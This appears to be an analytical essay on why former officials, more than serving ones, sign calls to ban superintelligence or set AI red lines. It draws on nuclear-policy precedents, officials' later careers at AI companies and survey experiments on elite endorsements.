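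What politicians say changes somewhat more. Romano (2017), in *When members of Congress announce their retirement, this is how they change*, compared the House speeches of 103 retiring members before and after their announcements, between 1997 and 2007. Afterwards, they acknowledged other viewpoints more and expressed less certainty. The change was greatest in the first few months and then partly faded.

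This result is hard to reconcile with explaining the AI signatures only by the freedom that comes with leaving office. A call to forbid something "under any circumstances" is about as certain as political language gets. Romano measured style, not policy positions, so a retiring member could speak with more nuance and still favour a ban. But his data give no reason to expect people to become more absolute when they leave.

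### How far a last term resembles retirement

A governor in a final term no longer faces re-election, but still has colleagues to placate and secret reports to read, and must live with the results of their decisions until the term ends. Studies of final terms therefore test only the part of the free-to-speak account that concerns fear of voters. They can't test what happens when an official's responsibility or access to information ends.

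Ministers are also unlikely to avoid supporting a ban on superintelligence out of fear of voters, since polls in the United States and Britain show majorities against building it. But a prime minister can dismiss a minister, and an ally can cancel an agreement, whatever voters think. So even if term limits have only a small effect on how legislators vote, leaving a cabinet could have a larger effect on what ministers say.

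Some politicians run for office again after reaching a term limit. Brazilian mayors could return after sitting out a term, and Ferraz and Finan report that 12% of the second-term mayors won election again in 2008, while 9% ran for higher office. A departing politician's vote also still helps decide what becomes law, which a signature on a petition rarely does, so a politician who votes cautiously to the end might still sign freely a year later.

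These differences make individual histories worth looking at, even though a few famous cases can't show what usually happens.

### Robert McNamara on using nuclear weapons first

McNamara, the US defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, is the best-known example of an official who says he held the same view all along. He writes in *In Retrospect* (McNamara and VanDeMark, 1995) that he advised Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, in long private conversations, never to start a nuclear war. He believed both accepted the advice. None of them could discuss it in public, because NATO's policy was to keep the option of using nuclear weapons first if it was losing a conventional war.

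McNamara publicly challenged that policy in 1982. Time's *Four foreign policy experts question the "first-use" doctrine* describes a Washington press conference where he spoke for a group that included McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser to the same two presidents. The next year he went further and argued in *Military role of nuclear weapons* that nuclear weapons were useless except to deter the Soviet Union from using its own.

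McNamara went straight from the Pentagon to the presidency of the World Bank, where he stayed until 1981. Attacking NATO strategy would have been very awkward in that job too. He spoke 14 years after leaving the Pentagon, but within a year of leaving public office if we date his departure to 1981. On that dating, his case fits the free-to-speak account, which predicts that people speak up soon after they leave.

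The account's weakness is that it rests on McNamara's own word. He had already given it in his 1983 article, but that was some 20 years after the early conversations, and both presidents were dead by then.

Even if McNamara's memory was accurate, the private advice and the public policy could both have been reasonable. NATO wanted the Soviet Union to fear a nuclear response, and that fear could be useful even if no president intended to give the order. A defence secretary who admitted there was no such intention would have weakened the deterrent. By 1982 McNamara could admit it without speaking for the government. He was freer to be honest because his words now mattered less to the alliance, so his case fits both the account based on freedom and the one based on responsibility.

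### General Lee Butler on abolishing them

Butler commanded America's strategic nuclear forces from 1991 until he retired in February 1994. In December 1996 he called for the elimination of all nuclear weapons. In *Statement by US General Butler 12/4/96* (Butler, 1996), he described moving from "staunch advocate of nuclear deterrence to public proponent of nuclear abolition". He had mainly changed his mind, and he began to do so while still in uniform.

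Butler had already pushed for nuclear cuts while in office. The Center for Public Integrity, drawing largely on his memoir, recounts a 1989 meeting at which energy officials presented plans to double the capacity of the nuclear weapons complex. Butler, then a senior planner for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told them that the military would instead cut its requirements by half. Two years later he told the big defence contractors to start shrinking their nuclear business. These were large cuts, but he still wanted to keep the remaining weapons.

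Two things seem to have moved Butler further. As commander he saw the war plans in detail, with some 12,000 targets, and took part in monthly drills in which someone playing the president had about ten minutes to decide and always asked for Butler's recommendation. He then left the service confident that the government would pursue deep reductions, but by late 1996 he thought the opportunity was closing, and he gave that as his reason for speaking. In a later talk, *General Lee Butler Reflects on Working Toward Peace*, he said the change in his views was "not an epiphany".

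The information account doesn't fit Butler well, because his doubts grew out of what he learned from secret documents. Franklin Miller, a Pentagon official and close friend, investigated the same plans and found errors just as alarming, such as NATO aircraft assigned to bomb targets that American missiles would already have destroyed. Miller got that problem fixed but, unlike Butler, still supports a substantial arsenal.

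Butler could not disclose everything after he retired, because classification rules still bind retired generals. The Pentagon's Joint Staff removed some details from his manuscript. AI officials who signed secrecy agreements would have the same difficulty, and could state their conclusions in public but not all the evidence for them.

Others may have agreed and kept quiet. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *Question and Answer Session at the National Press Club Newsmakers Luncheon* records Butler saying that he had received countless calls and letters of support, some from people still serving, though officers who disagreed had less reason to contact him. In the same session he said he knew of nobody who had done anything but applaud the effort to reopen the debate, but in his memoir he wrote that his campaign had cost him "innumerable friends". Former officials' accounts of these episodes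 vary with the year and the audience, which is a reason to treat McNamara's with caution too.

Some leaders called for abolition both in office and afterwards. Cerniello (1998) reports that 117 civilian leaders from 46 countries, including Jimmy Carter and Mikhail Gorbachev, endorsed eliminating nuclear weapons in a statement that Butler helped to present. Carter had named the same goal in his 1977 inaugural address, and Gorbachev had proposed in 1986 to abolish nuclear weapons by the end of the century. The 1998 signatories demanded more in the near term, asking governments to take weapons off alert immediately. As president, Carter could have ordered that for American forces but didn't. That fits the account based on responsibility, but the Soviet Union still existed then, so changed circumstances could explain the difference equally well.

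As president, Barack Obama endorsed a world without nuclear weapons but also planned to modernise the American arsenal, which the Pentagon estimated would cost $350 billion to $450 billion over ten years. Butler, who had left office, opposed the modernisation. He could object to spending that conflicted with the goal, while Obama needed the Senate's votes for his arms treaty with Russia and had allies who relied on the weapons.

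### Juan Manuel Santos on drug prohibition

Santos, who signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines as a former president of Colombia, questioned global drug policy while he was still in office. In The Observer's *It is time to think again about the war on drugs* (2011), he said he would welcome legalising drugs if that was what it took to remove the violent profit from trafficking and the world agreed. The Guardian (2011) called him the highest-profile incumbent to question openly whether global drug laws needed an overhaul.

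Santos also said that Colombia would not act alone and that he would not become the "vanguard of that movement", because "then I will be crucified". A year later he told Philps (2012), in *President Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia*, that fighting the drug trade sometimes felt like pedalling a stationary bicycle.

His case counts against a strict version of the free-to-speak account. While he was president of a country that depended heavily on American military aid, he said in a newspaper interview that he might accept the end of a policy Washington had championed for decades. Office did affect the form of the statement, since he made it conditional on agreement by other countries and left it to somebody else to lead. After his presidency ended in 2018, he took a more active part by joining the Global Commission on Drug Policy, which includes many former presidents and advocates legal regulation,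 but the direction of his opinion had already been public for years.

A president could say that a ban on superintelligence would be welcome if the United States and China agreed to one, and could do so without signing a campaigner's list. A sitting leader's sympathy for a ban would therefore be more likely to appear in interviews and speeches than on lists of signatories, so a comparison of former and sitting leaders should cover both.

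### The AI signatories

Most of the former officials who signed the AI calls have no position from their time in office to compare with their later one. The table lists eleven of the better-known political signatories and the year each left the post named.

| Signatory | Post | Left in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mary Robinson | President of Ireland | 1997 |
| Mike Mullen | Chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff | 2011 |
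| Enrico Letta | Prime minister of Italy | 2014 |
| Yanis Varoufakis | Finance minister of Greece | 2015 |
| Jon Wolfsthal | US National Security Council | 2017 |
| Juan Manuel Santos | President of Colombia | 2018 |
| Ahmet Üzümcü | Head of the chemical weapons watchdog | 2018 |
| Francisco Sagasti | President of Peru | 2021 |
| Susan Rice | Domestic policy adviser to Joe Biden | 2023 |
| Csaba Kőrösi | President of the UN General Assembly | 2023 |
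| Audrey Tang | Digital minister of Taiwan | 2024 |

Eight of the eleven left office before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and few governments discussed a ban on superintelligence before then. The question hardly came up while Mullen and Letta were in office, so nobody had to silence them. They must have formed most of their current opinions on superintelligence as private citizens.

Rice and Wolfsthal did work in a White House that considered the question. In October 2016 the Obama administration published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI should have little effect on current policy. Science and technology officials wrote the report, and it doesn't show what Rice or Wolfsthal thought. AI has also improved so much since then that someone could consistently have agreed with the report in 2016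 and signed the Statement on Superintelligence in 2025.

Rice is more interesting because she returned to government, running domestic policy for Biden until May 2023, about six months after ChatGPT appeared. Advice to a president is normally private, so even if she made no public remarks on AI in those months, that would be little evidence of her views.

Tang's case comes closest to a real before-and-after comparison. Tang signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk as a minister and the Red Lines call, which asks more of governments, after leaving the ministry. But the Red Lines call did not exist in 2023, and Tang was still representing Taiwan as an ambassador in 2025. The two signatures mainly show that Tang expressed alarm while still in the cabinet.

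Üzümcü did not need to change his mind to support a prohibition on dangerous AI. He had spent eight years, until 2018, running the organisation that inspects chemical plants and verifies the destruction of chemical weapons under a worldwide ban. In his comment for the Global Call for AI Red Lines, he says that countries have a "vital common interest" in preventing AI from doing serious and potentially irreversible damage.

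Former British technology ministers who served after 2022 would make better test cases, because AI was part of their job and Hansard, the official record of parliament, preserves what they said about it. But ministers speaking in parliament give the government's agreed position. If a former minister signs a letter that clearly differs from a speech they gave in office, they may have changed their mind, or they may no longer be bound by collective responsibility. Only private papers or colleagues' testimony would show which.

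### More candid or less accountable

People who trust former officials say those officials have no job to protect. Some theory supports this. In Smart and Sturm's model in *Term Limits and Electoral Accountability*, politicians with less to gain from re-election choose policies closer to their own preferences. Voters learn from this "truthful" behaviour which politicians share their views, and so make better choices.

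Politicians can also become less parochial when they are less accountable to voters. *Distributive Politics and Electoral Incentives* (Aidt and Shvets, 2011) found that legislators in seven American states brought less state money to their own districts when they could not run again. Their own voters lost out, but other districts had been helping to fund that spending. A serving minister has a similar reason to protect investment at home from a ban that would benefit the whole world, while a former minister can give the worldwide risk more weight.

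Sceptics reply that the former minister gives the investment too little weight. In office, the finance ministry would have asked what the ban would cost and who would enforce it, but a petition goes through no such review. Butler's 1996 speech partly answers this. He pointed to practical steps that two expert groups had already worked out, but said the real issue was the willingness to start the journey, not the path. That is fair for a campaigner to say, though a government would still have had to choose the path.

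The two views are compatible, because people can be sincere even when they risk little by speaking. A former official's signature is fairly good evidence of what they believe, and certainly better evidence than a minister's silence is of the minister's beliefs. It is much weaker evidence of what the former official would do in power.

In 2012 Chuck Hagel, a US senator until 2009, signed a report by Global Zero, a campaign to abolish nuclear weapons, that outlined a cut to 900 American warheads and the removal of all land-based missiles. In January 2013, at the Senate hearing on his nomination as defence secretary, he described those proposals as illustrative and promised a strong deterrent. As secretary he supported modernising the missiles. Within a few weeks he had needed the Senate's votes, joined a government with its own policy and gained access to current secrets, so we can't tell from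 his case which of these mattered most. But a senator who used the 2012 report to predict his decisions in office would have been wrong.

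## Legacy, standing and paid work after office

Chuck Hagel had to explain away a signature because he wanted another job in government. A former official with no such plans risks less by signing, but may still want to join a company's board, take part in public debate or be remembered well.

### What leaders do next

Baturo's *Democracy, Development, and Career Trajectories of Former Political Leaders* traces 1,171 national leaders from the years 1960 to 2010, in both democracies and dictatorships. Of those who did not end up in jail or exile, almost half stayed in politics and nearly a third retired completely. About 10% took up non-profit or academic work, 8% went into business, 7% into public service (as ambassadors, for instance) and 4% into international organisations. Some did more than one of these.

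A former leader is roughly as likely to join a charity or a university as a company. In democracies, business is more common. *Blair disease?* (Baturo and Mikhaylov, 2016) found that one in seven democratic heads of state and government went into the private sector over the same period. Those who had presided over economic growth or cut public spending often did so, but the paper found no evidence that leaders manage to govern with a later employer in mind.

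Neither dataset goes past 2010 or covers ordinary ministers, generals and advisers, so the rates are only a rough guide to who works for AI companies now. They may also be too low. According to *Presidents in business* (Musella, 2014), becoming president or prime minister was until recently the last step before retirement or a quiet seat on the back benches, but recent leaders have been keen to use their prestige and contacts.

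### What a signature can bring or cost

A former president has no ministry or budget but can still lend their name to a campaign, which then promotes that name to journalists. Semafor's report on the Red Lines call, for example, named Mary Robinson and no other leader.

The most likely loss from signing is paid work. A company trying to build superintelligence is unlikely to choose someone who wants it banned to represent the company to governments. This matters more to people with a long career ahead. Robinson was 81 when she signed the Statement on Superintelligence and Mike Mullen was 79, while Rishi Sunak, Britain's prime minister until July 2024, was 45 when his jobs with two AI companies became public. Baturo found that younger leaders are more likely to start another career after office. Age doesn't fully explain who signs, though, since Enrico Letta and Susan Rice signed at about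 60.

A signatory will also look foolish if superintelligence arrives and does no harm. But thousands of other people will have made the same mistake, so the embarrassment should be bearable.

### The clubs of former leaders

The Elders has about a dozen active members and depends on private donors and foundations. Its members may not hold public office, and Aung San Suu Kyi gave up her honorary membership after she won a seat in Myanmar's parliament in 2012. This rule explains a little of why former leaders appear on calls to prohibit dangerous AI more than serving ones do, because the members' own names add only former leaders to the public record. The members can invite others to join them, and their March 2026 declaration also carries the name of Philip Thigo, whom The Elders list as Kenya's special envoy on technology.

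The Elders were interested in AI before either of the calls of autumn 2025. In February 2024, when Robinson was chair, the group and the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking decision-makers to deal with the climate crisis, pandemics, nuclear weapons and "ungoverned AI". The institute already had a working relationship with Robinson when it launched its Statement on Superintelligence 20 months later. She was the only former head of state whose signature it publicised.

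The Club de Madrid is much larger. According to Baturo, it began in 2001 and had close to a hundred former leaders as members by 2015. Baturo thinks such organisations give presidents less reason to cling to power, because they can expect a respected role afterwards. The club pays for its work with grants and donations from governments, foundations and companies. At its annual policy dialogue in 2019, the club discussed how AI could support democratic government, a different question from whether to ban it.

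Takeo Fukuda, a former prime minister of Japan, founded the InterAction Council in 1983. It also relies on outside donors. Its best-known text is the Universal Declaration of Human Responsibilities, which it proposed in 1997. Nuclear disarmament has been one of its regular subjects, so a call for AI red lines would suit it. But neither the council nor the Club de Madrid organised the Global Call for AI Red Lines or the Statement on Superintelligence.

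Robinson and Juan Manuel Santos, both signatories, belong to the Elders, which is much smaller than the two larger clubs of former leaders. If membership alone were enough to make people sign, those larger clubs should dominate the lists. A group's work and existing contacts seem to matter more than membership itself.

### Legacy as a testable claim

The legacy explanation is that former officials sign because they care how people will remember them. Almost any signature can fit this explanation after the fact, so testing it requires predictions. If it is right, former officials should favour causes that are visible, morally clear and easy to support. Most signatories should also already be known for similar causes, because another signature then adds to that reputation.

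The calls are certainly cheap and clear. Nobody has to give up anything to oppose machines that escape human control. Visibility fits less well. With Prince Harry and Steve Bannon among its signatories, the Statement on Superintelligence was at least as good a route to publicity as the Red Lines call, yet Robinson is the only former office-holder publicised on both. Gro Harlem Brundtland and Helen Clark put their names to The Elders' declaration, which attracted no such celebrities, and are not among the publicised names on the other two. (Perhaps nobody asked them.)

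The prediction about reputations is easier to check. Together, the two autumn campaigns publicised 15 former officials by name, not counting former legislators. The table groups the 15 by what they were best known for before they signed.

| Known mainly for | Signatories | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Peace, disarmament, human rights or the environment | Mary Robinson, Juan Manuel Santos, Ahmet Üzümcü, Jon Wolfsthal, Brice Lalonde, Csaba Kőrösi | 6 |
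| Science, technology or AI policy | Francisco Sagasti, Maria Chiara Carrozza, Gustavo Béliz, Mark Beall | 4 |
| Economic or social policy | Enrico Letta, Yanis Varoufakis, Maria João Rodrigues | 3 |
| Defence and national security | Susan Rice, Mike Mullen | 2 |

Some of these placements are debatable. Kőrösi worked on environmental sustainability before he presided over the UN General Assembly, but he could equally count as a career diplomat. Still, six of the 15 had a reputation for causes of this kind, surely more than among 15 former ministers picked at random. Santos won the Nobel Peace Prize for ending a civil war, and Robinson was the UN's High Commissioner for Human Rights and later campaigned on climate change.

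That partly supports the legacy explanation, but most of the signatories don't fit it. Four of the other nine had worked on science or technology policy. Carrozza is a professor of robotics, and Beall worked on AI policy at the Pentagon. Their expertise is a more likely reason for signing than a wish to be remembered as peacemakers.

### Why conviction predicts much the same

A former head of the chemical weapons watchdog probably believes that international bans can work, and a human rights lawyer probably cares about surveillance. If people sign what they believe, many signatories will have a record on similar causes, which is also what the legacy explanation predicts. The organisers' choices add to this pattern, since a campaigner who wants credible names for a treaty will start with people known for treaties.

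The ease of signing doesn't help distinguish conviction from concern for legacy either, because people who sincerely favour a ban will sign if it takes no sacrifice, and so will people who want to be seen favouring one. The two groups should behave differently when support requires sacrifice or when nobody will notice it. If signatories are sincere, some will spend months lobbying privately for a treaty, or will turn down a lucrative job that conflicts with their support for a ban. People who cared only about their legacy would do neither unless the story was likely to come out.

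As High Commissioner, Robinson criticised American conduct after the attacks of September 2001, including the treatment of prisoners, and she left the post in 2002 after Washington opposed extending her term. A preference for low-risk causes doesn't explain that criticism. It did add to her reputation in the long run, however, so a defender of the legacy explanation could claim it as well. But if the explanation fits both a low-risk signature and a high-risk stand, it doesn't predict anything.

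The same problem appears when former officials do the opposite and go to work for AI companies.

### Former officials at AI companies

| Person | Public post | Company role | When | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rishi Sunak | Prime minister until July 2024 | Senior adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic | October 2025 | Five for each job, four of them lasting until July 2026 |
| George Osborne | Chancellor until July 2016 | Head of OpenAI for Countries | December 2025 | Outside the two-year period for British ministers |
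| Nick Clegg | Deputy prime minister until May 2015 | Head of global affairs at Facebook, later Meta | October 2018 to January 2025 | Outside the two-year period |
| Paul Nakasone | Head of the US National Security Agency until February 2024 | OpenAI board member | Since June 2024 | General American limits on lobbying by retired officers |
| Matt Clifford | Prime minister's AI adviser until 2025, then still chair of a research agency | Managing director of international affairs at Anthropic | September 2026 | Agreed with his government department |

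Sunak's case is the best documented, because former British ministers had to ask a watchdog for advice on any job they took within two years of leaving office. In its *Advice Letter* (2025) on Anthropic, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments accepted that his dealings with the company had been limited to one roundtable and perhaps some large events, and that nobody could reasonably see the job as a reward for decisions he made in office. It was more worried about his access to ministers, who were still arguing over how to regulate AI. A former prime minister who called them on a company's behalf would look like a lobbyist whatever he said.

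The committee therefore told Sunak not to lobby the British government for Anthropic, initiate contact with the government on the company's behalf, or advise on bids and contracts connected with the government's work. It also told him to limit his advice to strategy, economics and geopolitics. These four conditions lapsed in July 2026, two years after his last day as a minister. A fifth condition, which bars him from using privileged information from his time in office, has no end date.

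Sunak accepted the same five conditions for his job at Microsoft, which has far more business with the state. The committee's *Advice Letter* (2025) on that job mentioned an agreement worth £1.4 billion a year in public spending on the company's products. It also noted that Sunak's government had passed a competition law that could hurt Microsoft. The committee had no power to punish anyone who ignored its advice, and it closed three days after the date on both letters, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Petitgas, Franck*.

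Sunak told the committee that he would give his pay from both companies to the Richmond Project, a charity he and his wife had set up. He also explained his move by pointing to his 14 years in financial services before politics, which included investing in technology companies. That is plausible, since many former leaders in Baturo's data move back towards their earlier occupation. Robinson, a lawyer before she was president, went back to human rights.

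His former chief of staff, Liam Booth-Smith, had joined Anthropic's external affairs team a few months earlier, also subject to conditions, according to the committee's *Advice Letter* (2025) on the appointment.

Osborne publicly argues for a different policy from the signatories. He leads OpenAI's work with governments, and The Independent reported that on his appointment he called it "the most exciting and promising company in the world right now". In OpenAI's *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026), he warned that countries which make little use of advanced AI risk falling behind in ways that will be hard to reverse. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of countries says Canada has the energy and land* that he promoted Canada as a site for data centres that September, three months after ControlAI launched its campaign for Canada to negotiate a ban on superintelligence.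 The two requests are compatible in principle, because a ban would still permit data centres, but Osborne and ControlAI are asking Canadian politicians to worry about very different things.

Clegg is weaker counter-evidence than he looks. *Who Is Nick Clegg, Facebook's New Head of Global Affairs?* (Bach, 2018) described the Facebook he joined as a social media company in trouble over privacy and elections. He became president of global affairs in 2022, according to Data Center Dynamics. *Nick Clegg leaves top Facebook job after 'adventure of a lifetime'* (Hughes and Sherratt, 2025) reported that he announced his departure in January 2025, and he had left by the time Meta set up a laboratory devoted to superintelligence in the middle of that year. His career shows that a former deputy prime minister can become a technology company's envoy, but it is weak evidence of what he thinks of a ban.

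Nakasone's job is closer to the signatories' concerns. OpenAI (2024) put him on the board's Safety and Security Committee, which, according to Inside Philanthropy, can require fixes or delays before the company releases a model. He said the company's mission fitted his values and his experience in public service. American law bars retired generals of his rank from lobbying the Defense Department for two years, but not from sitting on a company's board. On 2 November 2026, OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll, a former US Army secretary, to advise on national security.

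### Matt Clifford's five days with two jobs

Clifford drew up the British government's AI action plan. He was also the first chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on ambitious research. He planned to remain chair after joining Anthropic, where his job covers relations with governments outside North America. The department responsible for ARIA had reviewed the arrangement and agreed that he would step back from any matter where a conflict of interest could arise, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*.

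That did not satisfy Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee. In a letter to the AI minister dated 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest" and asked how the government would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic. Clifford resigned as ARIA's chair three days later. *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (Jones, 2026) quotes him saying that he did not want the new job to distract from the agency's work. At the business secretary's request, he agreed to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor.

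When Clifford joined Anthropic, he said that no single actor should make the decisions that will shape AI's impact, and that people everywhere want "real agency" over the technology, according to The Stack. Several signatories of the Red Lines call could have said the same, but they want governments to agree on prohibitions, while Clifford expects to pursue that aim from inside a company.

### The Tony Blair Institute

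The Tony Blair Institute for Global Change is a useful comparison with The Elders. Blair founded it in 2016, nine years after he left Downing Street, and it advises governments in dozens of countries. Its main message on AI is that governments should adopt it faster, especially in public services, though it also takes safety seriously. In 2023 Blair and William Hague, a former foreign secretary, proposed a national laboratory to research and test safe AI.

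The Tony Blair Institute's largest donor is Larry Ellison, a founder of the software company Oracle, whose foundation had given or pledged about $350 million by 2025. Oracle supplies data centres to OpenAI, so Ellison gains if governments follow the institute's advice. The institute says that donors do not determine its policies. Blair was enthusiastic about technology in government long before Ellison began donating, so the funding does not show that he would have recommended anything else without it.

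Andrew Cooper, a political scientist at the University of Waterloo, observed that Blair and Bill Clinton combined paid work with personal foundations, which somewhat softened the impression that money drove their careers. This complicates the explanation that former leaders sign calls to ban superintelligence to protect their legacies. They can also do that by running an institute that promotes AI, or by advising an AI company and giving the pay to charity. If all three are good for a legacy, concern for legacy doesn't explain why anybody chose to sign.

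### Freedom to take either side

Robinson, Sunak and Osborne had all left government when they made their choices. The freedom to speak was not enough to make Sunak and Osborne call for a ban, and both went to work for companies that build frontier models. Sunak especially might have been expected to call for one, because as prime minister he hosted the first international summit on AI safety and set up an institute to test these models.

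People can do more after they leave office, and former officials have used that freedom in different ways. A few have signed calls for red lines or a ban, a few have joined AI companies, and most have done neither. Freedom helps explain why signatures come from former officials rather than serving ones, but not why a particular former official signs. To explain that, one has to look at beliefs, earlier careers, money, friendships and who happened to ask.

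The published record doesn't show how much each of legacy, standing and paid work influenced any individual. Whether someone was paid doesn't establish whether they are sincere. Unpaid signatories still get attention and standing, and Sunak said he would not benefit financially from either of his company advisory jobs. Nor does working for a developer show that a person thinks the technology is safe. Paul Christiano, who had led AI safety work at the US government's AI Safety Institute, joined OpenAI's non-profit board in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he saw a meaningful risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He joined because he thought the company could reduce the risk if it rose to the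 occasion.

Some people who work for technology companies also sign calls for AI regulation. Kate Crawford, a senior researcher at Microsoft, signed The Elders' declaration, which rejects the idea that companies will regulate themselves.

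## How much endorsements by former officials move opinion and policy

Readers learn more when a senior Microsoft researcher signs a text rejecting self-regulation by companies than when a veteran disarmament campaigner does, because they expect the campaigner to sign. The office a signatory holds can also make a signature more informative, because people with something to lose are less likely to sign a text they only half believe.

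### What a signature tells an observer

Suppose an observer wants to know whether a minister is convinced that a ban on superintelligence is necessary, and starts by putting the chance at 20%. The organisers ask the minister to sign, and the minister does. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the new chance is

*convinced people who sign ÷ everyone who signs*

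In an example with invented figures, 20 of 100 retired ministers are convinced that dangerous AI should be prohibited. If 60% of the convinced and 20% of the others sign a call to prohibit it, there are 12 convinced signatories and 16 unconvinced ones, so a signatory has a 43% chance of being convinced. Among 1,000 serving ministers, 200 are convinced, but signing could end their careers, so only 5% of the convinced and 0.25% of the others sign. That gives ten convinced signatories and two unconvinced ones, which raises the chance to 83%.

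| | Retired minister | Serving minister |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of signing if convinced | 60% | 5% |
| Chance of signing if not convinced | 20% | 0.25% |
| Chance of being convinced, after signing | 43% | 83% |
| Chance of being convinced, after declining | 11% | 19% |

The serving minister's signature is better evidence because being in office deters the unconvinced from signing much more than it deters the convinced. If it had cut both groups' willingness to a tenth, to 6% for the convinced and 2% for the unconvinced, the signature would be rarer but no more informative than the retired minister's. As the last row shows, an observer learns almost nothing when a serving minister declines to sign, since nearly everyone in that position declines.

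Most observers care less about the minister's beliefs than about whether a ban is a good idea. Say they give a 30% chance that the case for one is strong. A disarmament campaigner would sign with a probability of 90% if the case is strong and 60% if it is weak, so the campaigner's signature raises the 30% only to 39%. A general who spent a career defending weapons programmes would sign with a probability of 30% if the case is strong and 3% if it is weak. The general's signature raises it to 81%. (This assumes that the general has looked at the evidence. Commanding a fleet or an army does not teach anyone how AI systems fail.)

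But the organisers choose whom to ask and publicise only those who agree, so a surprising name is much weaker evidence than it seems unless the number of refusals is known. If they approach 100 such generals and the case is weak, there is still a 95% chance that at least one signs. An observer who learns only that some general signed should therefore raise their confidence that the case is strong from 30% to 31%. Three signatures out of 100 would even suggest that the case is weak, because a strong one should have produced about 30.

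In practice, whether former officials sign also often depends on who asks them. Good Authority's *Three things to know about military endorsements for the 2020 campaign* cites an analysis by Zachary Griffiths and Olivia Simon of more than 1,340 endorsements of American presidential candidates by retired officers between 2004 and 2016. The officers seem to have made these endorsements more because fellow officers asked them to than because of their own party preferences.

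Signatories may not share a letter's stated reasons either. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. *Why They're Worried* (2023), based on interviews with experts who signed, found that their concerns varied widely and that they did not all share the fears about existential risk expressed in the letter. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi valued it as a public statement that AI is too important to leave to the free market, so it would be wrong to count his signature as support for the pause or a prediction of extinction.

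### What experiments find

Researchers can measure how an endorsement changes opinions by telling some people about it, telling others nothing, and asking everyone the same question.

The largest body of work concerns American officers. In summer 2012, James Golby, Kyle Dropp and Peter Feaver surveyed 5,500 adults about military interventions abroad and told some of them what senior military leaders thought. Military opposition reduced support for using force by 7 percentage points, and military support raised it by 3, according to *Public Endorsements by Senior Military Influence American Attitudes* (2013), a summary by CNAS, the Washington think tank that published the study. *Elite Military Cues and Public Opinion About the Use of Military* (Golby, Feaver and Dropp, 2018) reported the same imbalance across nearly 12,000 interviews. Officers' views influenced opinion mainly by changing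 people's beliefs about a mission's legitimacy, and less by changing whether they expected it to succeed.

If that carries over to AI, officials who warn against building something may have an advantage over officials who recommend it. A serving general who warned against a ban would have the same advantage.

Endorsements do much less when people have already made up their minds. In October 2020 Golby and Feaver told some voters that most retired generals and admirals supported Joe Biden or Donald Trump, and told others the same about most members of the military. Each group had about 850 people. No endorsement changed the overall result, they report in Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for general readers. Among independents, about 12% of the sample, support for Biden was nearly 10 points higher after a military endorsement, probably because it surprised them. That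 adds only about one point across the whole electorate. With roughly 100 independents in each group, the difference could easily be chance, though the pair had found the same in 2012.

In these experiments it made no difference whether the endorsement came from retired or serving officers. About 60% of the public thought retired officers' views closely or somewhat closely reflect those of people on active duty, and almost 80% of civilians who follow military news thought so. So the public does not give retired officers' views less weight, although the example above recommends it. Nearly 60% did not know whether James Mattis and David Petraeus, two of the best-known American generals of recent decades, were still serving, or had never heard of them. On a list of signatories, the title "former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff" probably influences readers more than the name "Mike Mullen".

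The effect of an endorsement on opinion seems to depend most on whether the issue already divides the parties. Guisinger and Saunders (2016), in *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues*, ran nine experiments in one 2012 national survey, with more than 1,750 respondents on eight of the issues and 884 on the ninth. Some respondents read only a description of the policy, and others also read the views of experts described as Democrats, as Republicans or without a party. The table gives the results for experts without a party on five of the issues.

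| Position the experts favoured | Democrats who agreed, and change | Republicans who agreed, and change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use the World Trade Organization's dispute system more | 19%, up 16 points | 13%, up 23 points |
| Do not retaliate over China's currency | 13%, up 23 points | 8%, up 16 points |
| Join the International Criminal Court | 8%, up 12 points | 36%, up 27 points |
| Limit emissions by cap and trade | 58%, no clear change | 18%, no clear change |
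| Do not bomb Iran's nuclear programme | 60%, no clear change | 22%, no clear change |

On emissions, where the parties were far apart, only Republican experts had any effect, raising agreement among Republicans by 11 points and lowering it among Democrats by the same amount. Polarisation was low on intervention in Syria, but neither party's voters moved much, which Guisinger and Saunders attribute partly to weariness after the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

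A ban on superintelligence doesn't fit neatly into any of these rows. When the 2025 calls appeared, the ban was not a partisan issue in the United States, so neutral former officials could in principle have persuaded people in both parties. But a majority already opposed building superintelligence, which left fewer people to persuade. The issue may have begun to divide the parties since Trump rejected international control of AI at the United Nations in September 2026.

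Governments can also move public opinion by arguing against a ban. Herzog, Baron and Gibbons, in *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, asked 1,219 Americans whether their country should join the treaty that prohibits nuclear weapons. Without any message, 72% of women and 58% of men were in favour. Support was 17 points lower among people who read the US government's argument that the country needs the weapons for protection, and 19 points lower among those who read that the treaty has weak enforcement and verification. The messages did not change people's broader attitudes to nuclear weapons. Daarstad, Park and Balogh (2023), in *A Comment on Herzog, Baron, and Gibbons (2022)*, reran the analysis and confirmed the results.

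A government could raise the same objection about enforcement to any of the AI calls, most easily to the Statement on Superintelligence. Participants in the experiment heard no reply from the treaty's supporters, so the drop would probably be smaller in a real debate. Still, majorities as large as those campaigners report for a superintelligence ban could shrink to about half once a government explains why it objects.

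No published experiment appears to have tested the effect of a former official's endorsement of an AI ban. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people at a Harvard book talk that March, who left more worried about AI than when they arrived. The survey had no comparison group, and the attendees had chosen to come and heard a long argument rather than reading a list of signatories.

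### The retired generals and landmines, 1996

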